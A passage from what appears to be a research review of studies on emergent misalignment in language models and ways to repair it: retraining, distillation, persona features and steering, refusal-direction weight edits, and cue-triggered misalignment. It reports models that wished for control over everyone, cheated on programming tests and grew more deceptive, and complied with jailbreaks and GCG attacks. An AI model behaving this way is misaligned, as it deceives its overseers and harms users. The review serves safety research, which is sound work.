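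Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, crossed three domains (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing a text and summarising one). Each of the 12 combinations had 4,100 training prompts, each with a good and a bad answer. In one medical prompt, a user who feels well after nine months on an antidepressant asks about stopping it. The bad answer encourages stopping, and the good one sends the user back to the doctor who prescribed it. In the summarising tasks, the bad answers leave out a passage's warnings.

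The researchers misaligned a separate copy of a model on each cell, then tried to repair every copy with the good answers from each cell in turn. They ran all 144 combinations on each of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo-3-7B. They tested each resulting model on 240 new prompts covering 29 subjects, with four answers to each prompt.

Misalignment spread more to new domains than to new tasks. A model that had learned to tutor badly in medicine tended to tutor badly in finance too, but the effect weakened when the task changed. The training task also affected how much misalignment appeared overall. Averaged over all 12 cells, OLMo's misalignment rate was 62.7% after training on bad tutoring data and 24.2% after training on bad summaries. Across training domains, the average ranged only from 45.5% to 47.9%.

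Repair did not depend on the task in this way. Training on good answers from nearly any cell brought the misalignment rate close to zero in all three models, whichever cell had misaligned them. For example, sound summaries of sports articles would usually repair a model that bad financial advice had misaligned.

The grid is evidence that repair is broad, but not that it is quick, because each repair used as many examples as the fine-tuning that caused the damage, with the same training settings. The researchers generated the good answers for every subject with instructions to be cautious and evidence-based and to refer people to professionals where appropriate. The model therefore learned some prudence along with the subject in each repair, which might be why nearly all the repairs worked.

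Separate experiments with *distillation*, in which a student model learns to match a teacher model's outputs, partly address this worry. Askin and colleagues found that an aligned teacher could restore misaligned students across all the data sources they tried, including mathematics problems, though the amount of recovery varied. This worked even when the training text was the misaligned data itself, because the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each word, and an aligned teacher assigns low probability to bad advice.

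Distillation was better at restoring alignment than at removing it. In Llama, misaligned teachers had an average misalignment rate of 52.1%, but their students reached only 29.8% to 41.2%, depending on the method. Aligned teachers restored misaligned students almost completely. Filtering may explain part of this difference, since the researchers removed bad answers from the misaligned teachers' text but didn't filter the aligned teachers' text. It can't explain all of it, because the students that reached 41.2% trained on their own unfiltered answers. The researchers suspect that the models' extensive earlier safety training makes alignment easier to restore.

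They also found task-based spread in a small GPT-2 model trained from scratch on artificial strings, which contained no characters to imitate. Each question had two valid answers, and they arbitrarily labelled one "aligned" and the other "misaligned". Fine-tuning on "misaligned" answers for one task affected the same task in other domains much more than it affected unrelated tasks. This pattern of spread therefore doesn't require a change of character.

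### A feature for morally dubious characters

OpenAI's explanation of both the damage and the repair does involve characters. It depends on a tool for reading a model's internal state, which at any layer is a long list of numbers, h. Single numbers in the list rarely have a clear meaning. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that learns to rebuild the list from a few entries in a large dictionary:

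h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, called a *feature* or latent, and aᵢ is its activity on the current token. Wang and colleagues used a dictionary of 2.1 million features and allowed only 64 to be active at once. This limit often makes features correspond to things a person can recognise, such as sarcasm. The researchers trained the autoencoder on GPT-4o's base model as it processed pretraining documents, because they expected the concepts that govern generalisation to form during pretraining.

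They then looked for features that fine-tuning had changed. They measured average activity on the 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. To learn whether a feature caused misbehaviour or merely accompanied it, they used *steering*, which adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the internal state at every token:

h → h + αd

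A positive α amplifies the feature and a negative one suppresses it. The researchers chose the strongest setting that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. They found ten features that could produce misbehaviour in the original GPT-4o when amplified and reduce it in the misaligned versions when suppressed.

The most powerful of the ten features, which Wang and colleagues call the *toxic persona* feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, including a Nazi war criminal and a scheming villain in fan fiction. It also responds strongly to jailbreak prompts that tell the model to play an unrestrained character, and less to other jailbreaks. When they amplified it in GPT-4o and offered the model one wish, the response was a wish for unlimited control over everyone's lives. In their main comparison, the rise in this feature's activity separated every misaligned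 model from every aligned one.

According to OpenAI's shorter account, suppressing the feature almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but reduced it less in one trained on bad legal information. Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, provide a different kind of evidence. After reinforcement learning that rewarded insecure code or bad advice, versions of OpenAI's o3-mini sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were answering as a "bad boy" or another edgy character.

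Another test helps explain why so little correct data is enough. Amplifying the toxic persona feature in the original GPT-4o made the model better at predicting the answers in every bad-advice dataset and worse at predicting those in almost every good-advice dataset. Training on bad advice on any subject therefore favours increasing the feature's activity. By the same reasoning, training on good advice should favour decreasing it, and the activity did fall during both repairs.

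After the repair with health advice, however, the feature remained more active than it had been before the damage. This could matter even though the misalignment rate was only 0.5%. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data, the feature's activity rose noticeably at 5% bad data, while the misalignment rate was still 0%. A version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests also showed higher feature activity and a 0% misalignment rate, and it had become more deceptive. Wang and colleagues did not establish what the leftover activity does in the health-repaired model, but a low score on the 44 prompts doesn't show that the model has fully recovered.

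The ten features fit the idea of a single evil character less well, because several of them track sarcasm or satire, including one for sarcastically bad advice. Amplifying the toxic persona made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without reducing its accuracy, while amplifying a satire feature did reduce its accuracy. No single feature reproduced any fine-tuned model's full pattern of misbehaviour.

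Work on open-weight models has found similar features, with similar variety among them. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports a feature in Gemma 3 27B that resembled the toxic persona. Amplifying it produced a misalignment rate of 62%, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning. But in Gemma 2, the three strongest features each produced a distinct form of misalignment, and 20% of the candidate features could cause misalignment. Because so many features can cause misalignment, showing that a particular one does is weak evidence that fine-tuning works through it.

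*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues on *persona vectors*, directions associated with character traits. These vectors predict how fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and steering with them can strengthen or weaken the change. Being able to do both is stronger evidence, and it doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders.

### Reactivating the assistant

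In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025), Tom Dupré la Tour, one of Wang's co-authors, took 1,000 of the features whose activity had fallen most and amplified each one in the misaligned models. The feature whose activity had fallen most was also the best at restoring alignment. Amplifying it brought the misalignment rate below 1% in every model, with fewer than 1% of answers incoherent. The other features that restored alignment all made the models less coherent.

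This feature responds to instructional writing on the web. In conversations, it is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where it is more active than any other feature in the dictionary. Amplifying it makes answers clear, neutral and practical, and suppressing it makes them whimsical and abstract. Dupré la Tour calls it the *assistant persona* feature. Many of the other features that restored alignment also relate to answering questions or giving advice.

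Suppressing these features in the original GPT-4o often did little to misalign it. Dupré la Tour concludes that the assistant features protect against misalignment, while the toxic persona and related features cause it. On this account, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the harmful features and weakens the protective ones, and a repair could target either change.

Steering doesn't change the weights, so a misaligned model that gives good answers under steering must have kept the ability to behave as an assistant. It's less clear that the feature restores a whole character. Steering towards neutral, practical advice might make threats and rants unlikely, whatever else had changed. A better test would be whether steering also prevents harmful advice in a calm, professional tone, like the bad answers in Askin's dataset.

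Pushing a model towards any one virtue doesn't seem to be enough to realign it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used an honesty direction to steer a Llama-3.3-70B model that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. One method raised its honesty score from 46.2% to 79.4% and another raised it to 74.6%, both well above the original model's 56.3%, but the misalignment rate fell only from 40.7% to 24.2% and 20.8% respectively. The comparison with GPT-4o is loose because the model and steering method were different, but a model can evidently become more honest than it was before the harmful fine-tuning and still be badly misaligned.

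### Whether a model's description of itself follows the repair

If fine-tuning changes the character a model plays, it might also change how the model describes itself. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested this on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They misaligned the models with either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 samples of insecure code, then retrained them on correct answers to the same questions or on secure code.

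They measured harmfulness with 320 provocative prompts, such as a request for a joke about disabled people, and counted only the worst of ten answers to each. To measure intentions, they had the models choose between options such as avoiding harm and accepting it in pursuit of a goal. For self-assessment, the models rated themselves on scales such as good to evil, without seeing any examples of their own behaviour. Every measure runs from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), and these are averages over the three model sizes:

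| Measure | Wrong trivia | After correct trivia | Insecure code | After secure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Stated intentions | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Self-assessment | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

The original models scored close to zero. Self-assessment scores rose with the damage and fell with the repair, and their rank correlation with harmfulness across 15 models was 0.79. But in the trivia models, the repair reduced self-assessment scores by more than three quarters and harmfulness by only about two fifths, so anyone who relied on the self-assessments would have thought the repair nearly complete.

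The full-size GPT-4.1 recovered best from the trivia training, and its harmfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.18. Mini and nano remained clearly more harmful than they were originally. Repair with secure code did not help nano, whose harmfulness went from 0.21 to 0.23.

These repairs used far more data than the 120 examples that were enough for GPT-4o, yet they look much less successful. This may be mainly because many of the 320 test prompts ask for something harmful, so a high score can reflect a loss of refusals as well as emergent misalignment. Correct trivia answers contain no refusals, and Qi and colleagues (2023) found that ordinary fine-tuning data can weaken refusals on its own. Fine-tuning the original GPT-4.1 on only the correct trivia would show how much of the remaining harmfulness comes from this weakening.

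The trivia models also rated themselves as much more harmful when they chose between two words than when they gave a number. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning on bad answers may teach a model to describe itself as bad without any introspection. For instance, a model that had only learned to give wrong answers might call itself evil because that is the wrong answer.

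## Restoring behaviour without retraining: prompts, steering and weight repair

Retraining a damaged model on good examples may teach it something new as well as undo the damage, and the two effects are hard to separate. A developer can instead repair the model without new training examples by adding an instruction to the prompt, steering the model's internal state while it runs, or editing its weights using the original model as a guide. Prompts and steering leave the damaged weights unchanged, while editing the weights changes the model's default behaviour.

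### A safety prompt at test time

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, showed how much a prompt can do for lost refusals. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In one version the problems stood alone, and in another each followed Meta's recommended safety prompt, which tells the model to be helpful, respectful, honest and safe. They then gave every model 400 harmful requests, with and without the safety prompt. These are the harmful-compliance rates:

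| Fine-tuning on maths | Llama, tested without prompt | Llama, tested with prompt | GPT-3.5, tested without prompt | GPT-3.5, tested with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75% | 0.00% | 27.25% | 0.75% |
| Without safety prompt | 11.00% | 1.08% | 22.75% | 4.50% |
| With safety prompt | 6.83% | 18.08% | 36.25% | 27.00% |

Maths training without the safety prompt quadrupled Llama's rate to 11.00%, and adding the prompt at test time cut it to 1.08%. The model kept most of its improvement in maths. Training had raised its score from 20.3% to 33.4%, and it still scored 30.0% with the prompt. Fine-tuning on OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset, raised the rate more, to 36.25%, but the prompt still cut it to 2.50%.

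The GPT-3.5 result is weaker evidence of repair than it looks. The prompt cut the fine-tuned model's compliance rate from 22.75% to 4.50%, but the original model complied with 27.25% of the requests without it. The prompt mostly compensated for a weakness that GPT-3.5 had before fine-tuning. The damage from fine-tuning is visible only when both models have the prompt, with the original complying with 0.75% of the requests and the fine-tuned model with 4.50%.

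The method depends on a mismatch between the training and test formats. After fine-tuning with the safety prompt, Llama was less safe with the prompt than without it. The model had probably learned to answer whatever followed the prompt, so the prompt itself encouraged compliance. Using a different safety prompt at test time didn't solve the problem. Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend leaving the safety prompt out of fine-tuning and adding it at test time.

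A mismatch between the fine-tuning and test formats isn't enough on its own, however. After fine-tuning in a plain chat format, Llama complied with 20.50% of the requests in the Alpaca format, which also has no safety prompt. That was nearly twice its rate in the plain format.

The prompt also gave less protection against deliberate attacks. On the maths-trained Llama, it reduced the success rate of GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters to append to a request, from 36.7% to 15.0%. On the original model with the prompt, the rate was 2.0%.

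### What a prompt can show about emergent misalignment

The matching test for emergent misalignment would be to add a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) asking the model to be helpful, harmless and honest. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that paraphrasing a prompt, or adding a random token to the end, can change how misaligned the answers are. The instruction would therefore have to reduce misalignment more than neutral text of the same length before anyone could attribute the improvement to its meaning.

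System prompts can also worsen a model's behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4.1 whose insecure-code training had included a prompt calling it evil misbehaved when a new system prompt mentioned writing insecure code. The original model did not misbehave when given such prompts.

If a prompt alone restores good behaviour, the model can still behave well, but its default behaviour hasn't changed. The same Llama weights gave a rate of 11.00% or 1.08% depending on the prompt, and anyone who leaves the prompt out gets the higher rate. Restoring good behaviour this way also doesn't prove that the original safety training survived, because a safety prompt, like an opening apology, might draw on what the model learned in pretraining.

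### Steering towards honesty

Unlike a prompt, steering doesn't rely on the model following an instruction. Amplifying an assistant feature nearly eliminated misalignment in GPT-4o. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* tests the narrower question of whether making a model more honest also makes it better behaved in general.

The researchers obtained an honesty direction from the original Llama-3.3-70B. They wrote 50 scenarios in which the model had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asked about it. They used one system prompt to instruct the model to report the mistake truthfully and another to instruct it to deflect. They then fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal states during its replies. This gave them a direction v (of length one) that separates honest from dishonest replies,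 and a boundary m between the two kinds of reply.

During generation, the researchers measured how far each token's internal state h lay along the honesty direction, ρ = h·v, and intervened only if ρ was below m. They tried two corrections:

- *steer to target*: h → h + (s − ρ)v, which moves the state to a fixed point s on the honest side
- *steer to mirror*: h → h + 2α(m − ρ)v, which reflects the state across the boundary, or sends it further if α is above 1

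They then applied these corrections to the copy of the model that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. Both corrections made it more honest than the original model, but more than a fifth of its answers were still misaligned. Fine-tuning had lowered its average alignment score from 98.7 to 45.2 out of 100, and each correction raised it only to about 61.

Steering appears to set honesty to a new level, whatever the model's starting point, rather than restore the original disposition. On MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the misaligned model scored 79.4% when steered with the target method and 74.6% with the mirror method. A Llama-3.3-70B that had never become misaligned scored almost the same when steered, at 81.2% and 75.5%.

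An honesty vector from the original model still worked after fine-tuning had caused emergent misalignment, which shows that the direction remains usable. The researchers conclude that the direction did not move, but strong steering can work even if the direction has shifted somewhat. Comparing directions extracted separately from the two models would be a more direct test.

Steering can also impair abilities. The target method lowered the ordinary Llama's MMLU score from 82.2% to 65.8%. It often intervened on neutral text because that text fell below the honesty boundary. The mirror method made smaller corrections near the boundary, and the score fell only to 78.9%.

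Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off with refusals in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*. They steered one damaged model using the difference between the original model's average internal state on harmful prompts and the damaged model's. The harmful-compliance rate fell from 56.4% to 20.1%, but the score on the fine-tuning task also fell, from 94.3 to 86.6. A stronger version reduced compliance to 3.4% and the task score to 74.3.

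### Writing the refusal direction into the weights

A permanent edit can have the same effect as steering. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts with the original model's *refusal direction* r. This is the average internal state on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones, taken at the layer and token position where it affects refusals most. Removing r should stop the model refusing harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones.

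They then edit weight matrices W in one layer of the fine-tuned model:

W′ = W + α r rᵀ Π W

Here α sets the strength, and Π keeps only the output directions that are most active on harmful prompts. If the layer's old output was h, its new output is

h′ = h + βr, where β = α rᵀΠh

The edit therefore acts as steering whose strength varies with the input. It should have little effect on harmless prompts, because their outputs mostly lie outside the directions that Π keeps. It works only if some of the refusal signal has survived, since β is zero when h has no component to amplify.

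Chhabra and colleagues tested the method on publicly available medical, legal and financial versions of two chat models. The table gives harmful-compliance rates before and after the edit:

| Model | Plain requests | Under GCG attack | Harmful requests in its own field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 0% → 0% | 31% → 6% | 28.8% → 11.6% |
| Llama 2, law | 0% → 0% | 66% → 43% | 17.0% → 6.5% |
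| Llama 2, finance | 0% → 0% | 62% → 47% | 8.5% → 7.1% |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 1% → 0% | 36% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.4% |
| Gemma 2, finance | 21% → 0% | 66% → 1% | 71.8% → 7.0% |

Only the financial Gemma had stopped refusing many plain general requests, and the edit restored those refusals. The Llama models still refused all such requests before the edit, so most of their improvement was in resisting attacks. The original models might also have been vulnerable to these attacks, in which case the edit would have added protection as well as restoring it.

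In the medical Llama, layer 13's output along the refusal direction on harmful prompts was about a quarter smaller than in the original model. Almost all of this loss came from a weaker signal from earlier layers, rather than from changes to layer 13's own weights. The edit made up for the weaker signal but did not undo the changes that caused it.

Harmful and harmless prompts had also become harder to tell apart at layer 13. That fits poorly with Guo's routing account, in which the representation of harm stays intact. The conflict is limited, though, because this Llama still refused plain requests.

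The repair needs the original model because the fine-tuned model's refusal direction works less well. In a simpler version of the edit that omits Π, the original model's direction lowered the medical Llama's GCG rate from 31% to 4%, while the fine-tuned model's direction lowered it only to 25%.

On 1,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions, the edit changed the rate of needless refusals by at most 1.3 percentage points in any model, whereas a standard steering method raised it by about 90 points or more. However, ordinary instructions are an easy test of over-refusal.

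### Removing the noise from a fine-tuning update

Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, propose a repair that uses no safety data. They argue that a fine-tuning update contains a few strong patterns that carry the new task, along with random residue from training on small batches. The residue doesn't help with the task, and training doesn't penalise it, but it can damage other behaviour.

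To separate the two, they take the change in each weight matrix, Δ = W_tuned − W_original, and break it into simple patterns by singular value decomposition:

Δ = Σ sᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

Each singular value sᵢ measures the strength of one pattern. Random-matrix theory gives a threshold for separating signal from noise. For a square matrix, this threshold is about 2.858 times the median singular value. The method discards every pattern below the threshold and adds the rest back to the original weights.

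Abro and Tahir fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on harmless tasks. The repaired models kept about 97% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy on the new tasks. The share of harmful prompts that they refused changed as follows:

| Model and task | Original | Fine-tuned | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, pronoun puzzles | 96.0% | 81.0% | 94.5% |
| Qwen, question answering | 97.0% | 100.0% | 97.0% |
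| Qwen, medical exam | 95.0% | 99.5% | 91.5% |
| Llama, pronoun puzzles | 88.0% | 75.5% | 84.0% |
| Llama, question answering | 87.5% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Llama, medical exam | 87.5% | 79.0% | 84.0% |

In the four cases where fine-tuning had reduced refusals, the repair recovered between 59% and 100% of the loss. It also lowered Qwen's refusals of safe prompts to 4.0%, after training on question answering had raised them from 2.8% to 15.6%.

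It's less clear that noise caused the lost refusals. Discarding any large part of an update moves a model back towards the original, which could restore refusals whether or not the discarded part was random. A weighted average of the original and fine-tuned weights recovered 76% of lost *abilities*, compared with 81% for the noise filter. Comparing the two methods on refusals would help test whether noise was the cause. Noise also doesn't easily explain the result for the Qwen model trained on medical exams. Fine-tuning made it refuse more than the original, but after the repair it refused less than both the original and the fine-tuned version.

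The method also seems unsuited to emergent misalignment. The model is trained directly on bad advice, so the resulting disposition is probably among the strong patterns that the filter keeps. With low-rank adapters, the filter would remove essentially nothing. A rank-32 update to a matrix with thousands of rows and columns has at most 32 nonzero singular values, so the median, and therefore the threshold, is zero.

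### Copying selected weights from the original model

Yang and colleagues restore individual weights to their original values. They average the internal states of the original and fine-tuned models over 256 harmful prompts, at a layer two-thirds of the way through the network. They then calculate how changing each weight in the fine-tuned model would bring that model's average closer to the original's. A weight is a candidate for restoration if this change would move it towards its original value. Each round restores the most influential 0.2% of the candidates, so the standard 20 rounds restore at most 4% of the weights. The procedure stops early if performance on the fine-tuning task drops by more than 5%.

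The repair method was tested on 125 models, made by fine-tuning five chat models on five tasks with various amounts of harmful data mixed in. It lowered the average rate of compliance with harmful requests from 33.25% to 1.74%, while task performance fell by 2.9%. Fine-tuning on 100 purely harmful examples raised the average rate to 69.34% on the 330 requests written by Qi and colleagues (2023), and the repair lowered it to 1.26%.

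Copying back a small share of the original weights was enough to restore refusals, and the model kept most of its new skill. The lost refusals and the fine-tuning task must therefore be at least partly separable in the weights. Copying back every weight would not show what had survived fine-tuning, because it would simply recreate the original model.

Some repaired models complied with harmful prompts less often than they had before fine-tuning. In Gemma 2B, the repair made the average internal states for harmful and harmless prompts more alike, raising their cosine similarity from 0.81 to 0.97. Yang and colleagues think this helped the model refuse harmful prompts that the original model had mistaken for harmless ones. It could also make the model refuse harmless prompts.

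Fine-tuning on refusals reportedly worked less well than copying weights. This is hard to reconcile with the experiments in which ten refusals, or even one, brought compliance close to zero. Differences in training settings may explain the discrepancy.

### Filtering requests without changing the model

A system can also be made safer without changing the damaged model inside it. *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) adds a small side network that uses the fine-tuned model's internal states to score each prompt from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). The system refuses prompts that score above a threshold, and the fine-tuned model answers the rest. A separate network generates the side network's weights from the model's average internal states on a few calibration prompts, so each new model needs no further training.

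The filter reduced harmful response rates from 19–31% to below 1% on Qwen2-7B and Llama-3-8B models fine-tuned on datasets that the system had not seen. Average accuracy on the fine-tuning tasks stayed within 1% of its previous level. The side network adds only 3–4% more parameters, so the fine-tuned model's internal states probably still contain much of the information needed to recognise a harmful request. But Aliev and colleagues restored refusals only in the combined system, and without the side network the model would comply as often as before.

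Such a filter wouldn't help much with emergent misalignment, because it checks only the prompt, not the answer. A question about how to make money quickly is harmless, so the filter would probably pass it to the misaligned model.

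## Misalignment that survives restoration in particular contexts

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether a repair leaves conditional misalignment behind by fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 ordinary chat examples. The requests came from a public collection of user requests to an assistant, and GPT-4.1 wrote the answers. The largest repair took 2,500 weight updates, far more than the 30 to 35 that were enough for Wang and colleagues.

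The researchers then asked the eight standard questions both plainly and with a system prompt telling the model to format its answer like Python code. The instruction is harmless, and the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under it. After 10,000 chat examples, the repaired GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions, but with the system prompt its misalignment rate was 0.41%, about ten times as high.

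The 0.41% rate with the cue is still very small. It amounts to about ten answers in 2,400 (100 answers to each of eight questions from three separately trained models), compared with roughly one without the cue. In one repaired model, the researchers found substantial misbehaviour on only two of the eight questions.

The chat data also seems to have removed most of the cued misbehaviour. In a related experiment, GPT-4o trained on a dataset of 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers 25.0% of the time under the same cue. If the model in the repair experiment started from a similar rate, the repair removed more than 98% of its cued misalignment.

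The remainder probably isn't just noise, because the same pattern appeared in GPT-4.1, in the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1, and when Alpaca replaced the chat data. Other code-like framings also raised the rate, so the effect doesn't depend on one exact phrase.

### Mixing good and bad data

Much more misalignment remains under the cue when the good and bad examples are in the same dataset. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with the chat data in various proportions. Without the cue, GPT-4o's misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% in every mixture. With the cue, it was 22.3% at 20% insecure code and only slightly higher, 25.0%, at 90%. For GPT-4.1, the corresponding rates with the cue were 31.2% and 43.3%.

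The difference between 22.3% and 0.41% is surprising, because insecure code made up a larger share of the training data for the model repaired with 10,000 chat examples (about 6,000 of 16,000 examples, or 37.5%). The order of training probably explains the difference. Training on a mixed dataset reinforces insecure answers to coding requests until the end, while a later round of chat data doesn't reinforce them. A separate round of good data at the end might therefore work better than mixing the same data in, but a fair test would need to use equal amounts of each kind of data both ways.

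The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, the researchers built recipe datasets in which every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient and all other recipes were safe. GPT-4o fine-tuned on a dataset with 20% poisoned recipes gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers reworded the questions to mention fishing or the sea, three of the questions drew misaligned answers 1.4%, 4.3% and 8.7% of the time. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to some ordinary questions even when only 10% of the recipes were poisoned, so mixing in safe recipes doesn't always hide the problem completely.

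### Why a cue brings the behaviour back

Fine-tuning on bad data can lower the training loss by making a model worse in general or worse on prompts like those in the data. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that it does some of both, and that good data mainly reverses the general change. Ordinary chat examples rarely pair a code-like prompt with a good answer, so training on them does little to change how the model responds to code-like prompts.

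Mai and Kaczér (2026), in *ContextLift*, tested a more exact version of this explanation on Qwen2.5-7B. They divide a prompt into the situation x that the user describes and the request y. In a dataset of bad security advice, every prompt concerns security and every answer is bad. If the developer adds general safety data, those prompts concern other things and have good answers. The model can then predict whether an answer should be bad from x alone:

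P(bad answer | x concerns security) = 1

P(bad answer | x concerns something else) = 0

This is a *spurious correlation*, a pattern that holds in the training data but that the developer doesn't want the model to learn. The usual remedy is to add examples that break the pattern. Mai and Kaczér took sentences describing a user's situation from the fine-tuning data and attached them to copies of ordinary safety examples, leaving the good answers unchanged. In one copy, a user worries about security alerts on a laptop and then asks for the Instagram account of a character from *Frozen*.

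They fine-tuned the model on 5,400 examples of bad advice, adding 1,080 safety examples in the two protected versions. In the method they call ContextLift, half of the 1,080 were copies with an added situation. They then asked the standard questions with and without an opening sentence about the domain of the bad advice. Each cell gives the misalignment rate without the cue, followed by the rate with it:

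| Training data | Security | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice only | 36.0% → 63.4% | 37.7% → 69.5% | 34.4% → 75.3% |
| Plus general safety data | 1.9% → 18.9% | 2.9% → 41.9% | 5.6% → 58.2% |
| Plus ContextLift data | 1.2% → 2.6% | 1.7% → 6.1% | 6.0% → 12.8% |

General safety data nearly eliminated misalignment on plain questions but left a great deal when the cue was present. The copies removed most of that misalignment without increasing the amount of training. Because the safety data was part of the original fine-tuning, the result concerns preventing conditional misalignment rather than repairing it afterwards.

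Further tests helped identify which part of the copies mattered. Duplicating the safety examples without adding a situation had no clear effect, leaving cued rates of 22.1%, 39.8% and 59.1%. Adding situations from everyday chats unrelated to the bad advice lowered the rates to 6.0%, 15.3% and 22.3%. This achieved about three quarters of the full method's benefit, so the match with the bad data explains only part of the improvement. The model may also learn from everyday situations that an opening remark shouldn't determine how it answers the request that follows.

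In these experiments, broad misalignment can be hard to distinguish from the narrow behaviour a model was trained on. For example, a model trained to give bad medical advice may give more of it when a user mentions stomach pain in passing. Most of the misaligned answers that remained after ContextLift were of this kind. But such answers don't explain the main effect, because general safety data still left cued misalignment rates of 17.0%, 35.9% and 52.4% on prompts that couldn't be read as requests for advice in the domain.

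The method also doesn't remove the narrow behaviour. When users asked directly for security, legal or medical advice, the ContextLift models still gave misaligned answers more than 92% of the time. The results offer little evidence about insecure code, which barely misaligned this small Qwen model in the first place.

Training can spread a behaviour to similar prompts even when all the examples are good. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four small models on 1,000 examples in which selecting by sex was appropriate, such as animal breeding. On questions about fairness between men and women, the models' misalignment rates rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. Training on advice to keep and share research data had a similar effect on questions about people's private data. The models still showed almost no misalignment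 on the standard questions.

In the privacy experiment, adding good answers from the affected domain reliably helped, but adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not, even though these outnumbered the fine-tuning data four to one. Rewording the test questions to share as few words as possible with the training data reduced the effect without eliminating it, so the effect doesn't depend only on shared vocabulary. Bakman and colleagues found that prompts with similar internal representations in the original model moved in similar directions during fine-tuning. Moving a prompt's representation in that direction was enough to trigger the unwanted behaviour.

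The same mechanism would limit a repair. Good data should change behaviour most on prompts the model represents similarly to those in the repair set, and less on prompts that resemble the old bad data. This can't fully explain repair, because secure code and health advice improved GPT-4o's answers to questions about very different subjects. But it predicts that secure code would remove code-cued misalignment more efficiently than chat data would. Dubiński and colleagues used general chat and instruction data for their repairs, so they did not test this prediction.

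### Inoculation prompting

*Inoculation prompting* is a way to train on bad data without the bad behaviour spreading. During training, the developer adds an instruction that requests or excuses the bad behaviour, so the model is less likely to learn to behave badly in general. The developer leaves the instruction out when people use the model. The method reduces misalignment on standard questions, but it gives the model a new cue to associate with bad behaviour.

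Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, under an instruction to answer trivia wrongly and everything else truthfully. When they restored the instruction at test time, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions, none of which is trivia. The rate was 21.6% when another model had written the training answers and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them. Training on the model's own output (*on-policy* training) also eliminated misalignment under harmless variants of the instruction. On-policy training helped DeepSeek-V3.1 too, but not Qwen3-32B.

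Written reasoning in the training data also seems to reduce misalignment. In DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the original instruction was 18.4% in the ordinary version of the experiment and 3.1% when the training examples included reasoning that explained why a wrong answer was appropriate. But training on the same examples without the reasoning still gave a rate of only 6.3%, so much of the improvement must have come from something else, perhaps the format of the examples or the way the other model wrote its answers when it reasoned first.

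The cues can be difficult to predict. In one experiment, an instruction that meant the opposite of the inoculation prompt still brought out the persona that inoculation was supposed to suppress. This pattern isn't reliable, because how often the persona appeared varied greatly between training runs, and a different inoculation prompt produced a much narrower set of cues.

These results also weaken one of the original controls for emergent misalignment, which trained models on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on this data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the test prompt also mentioned preparing for a class. With the same prompt, the rate was near zero for GPT-4.1 trained on secure code. The rate for GPT-4o trained on the insecure code was 0.3%, so the control may be more reliable in some models than in others.

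Further training can target the cue directly. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, began with three inoculated models from the Llama and Qwen families. For each question q, they collected the model's answer y without the inoculation prompt c. They then restored the prompt and trained the model to give the same answer, minimising

−Σ log p_θ(y | c, q)

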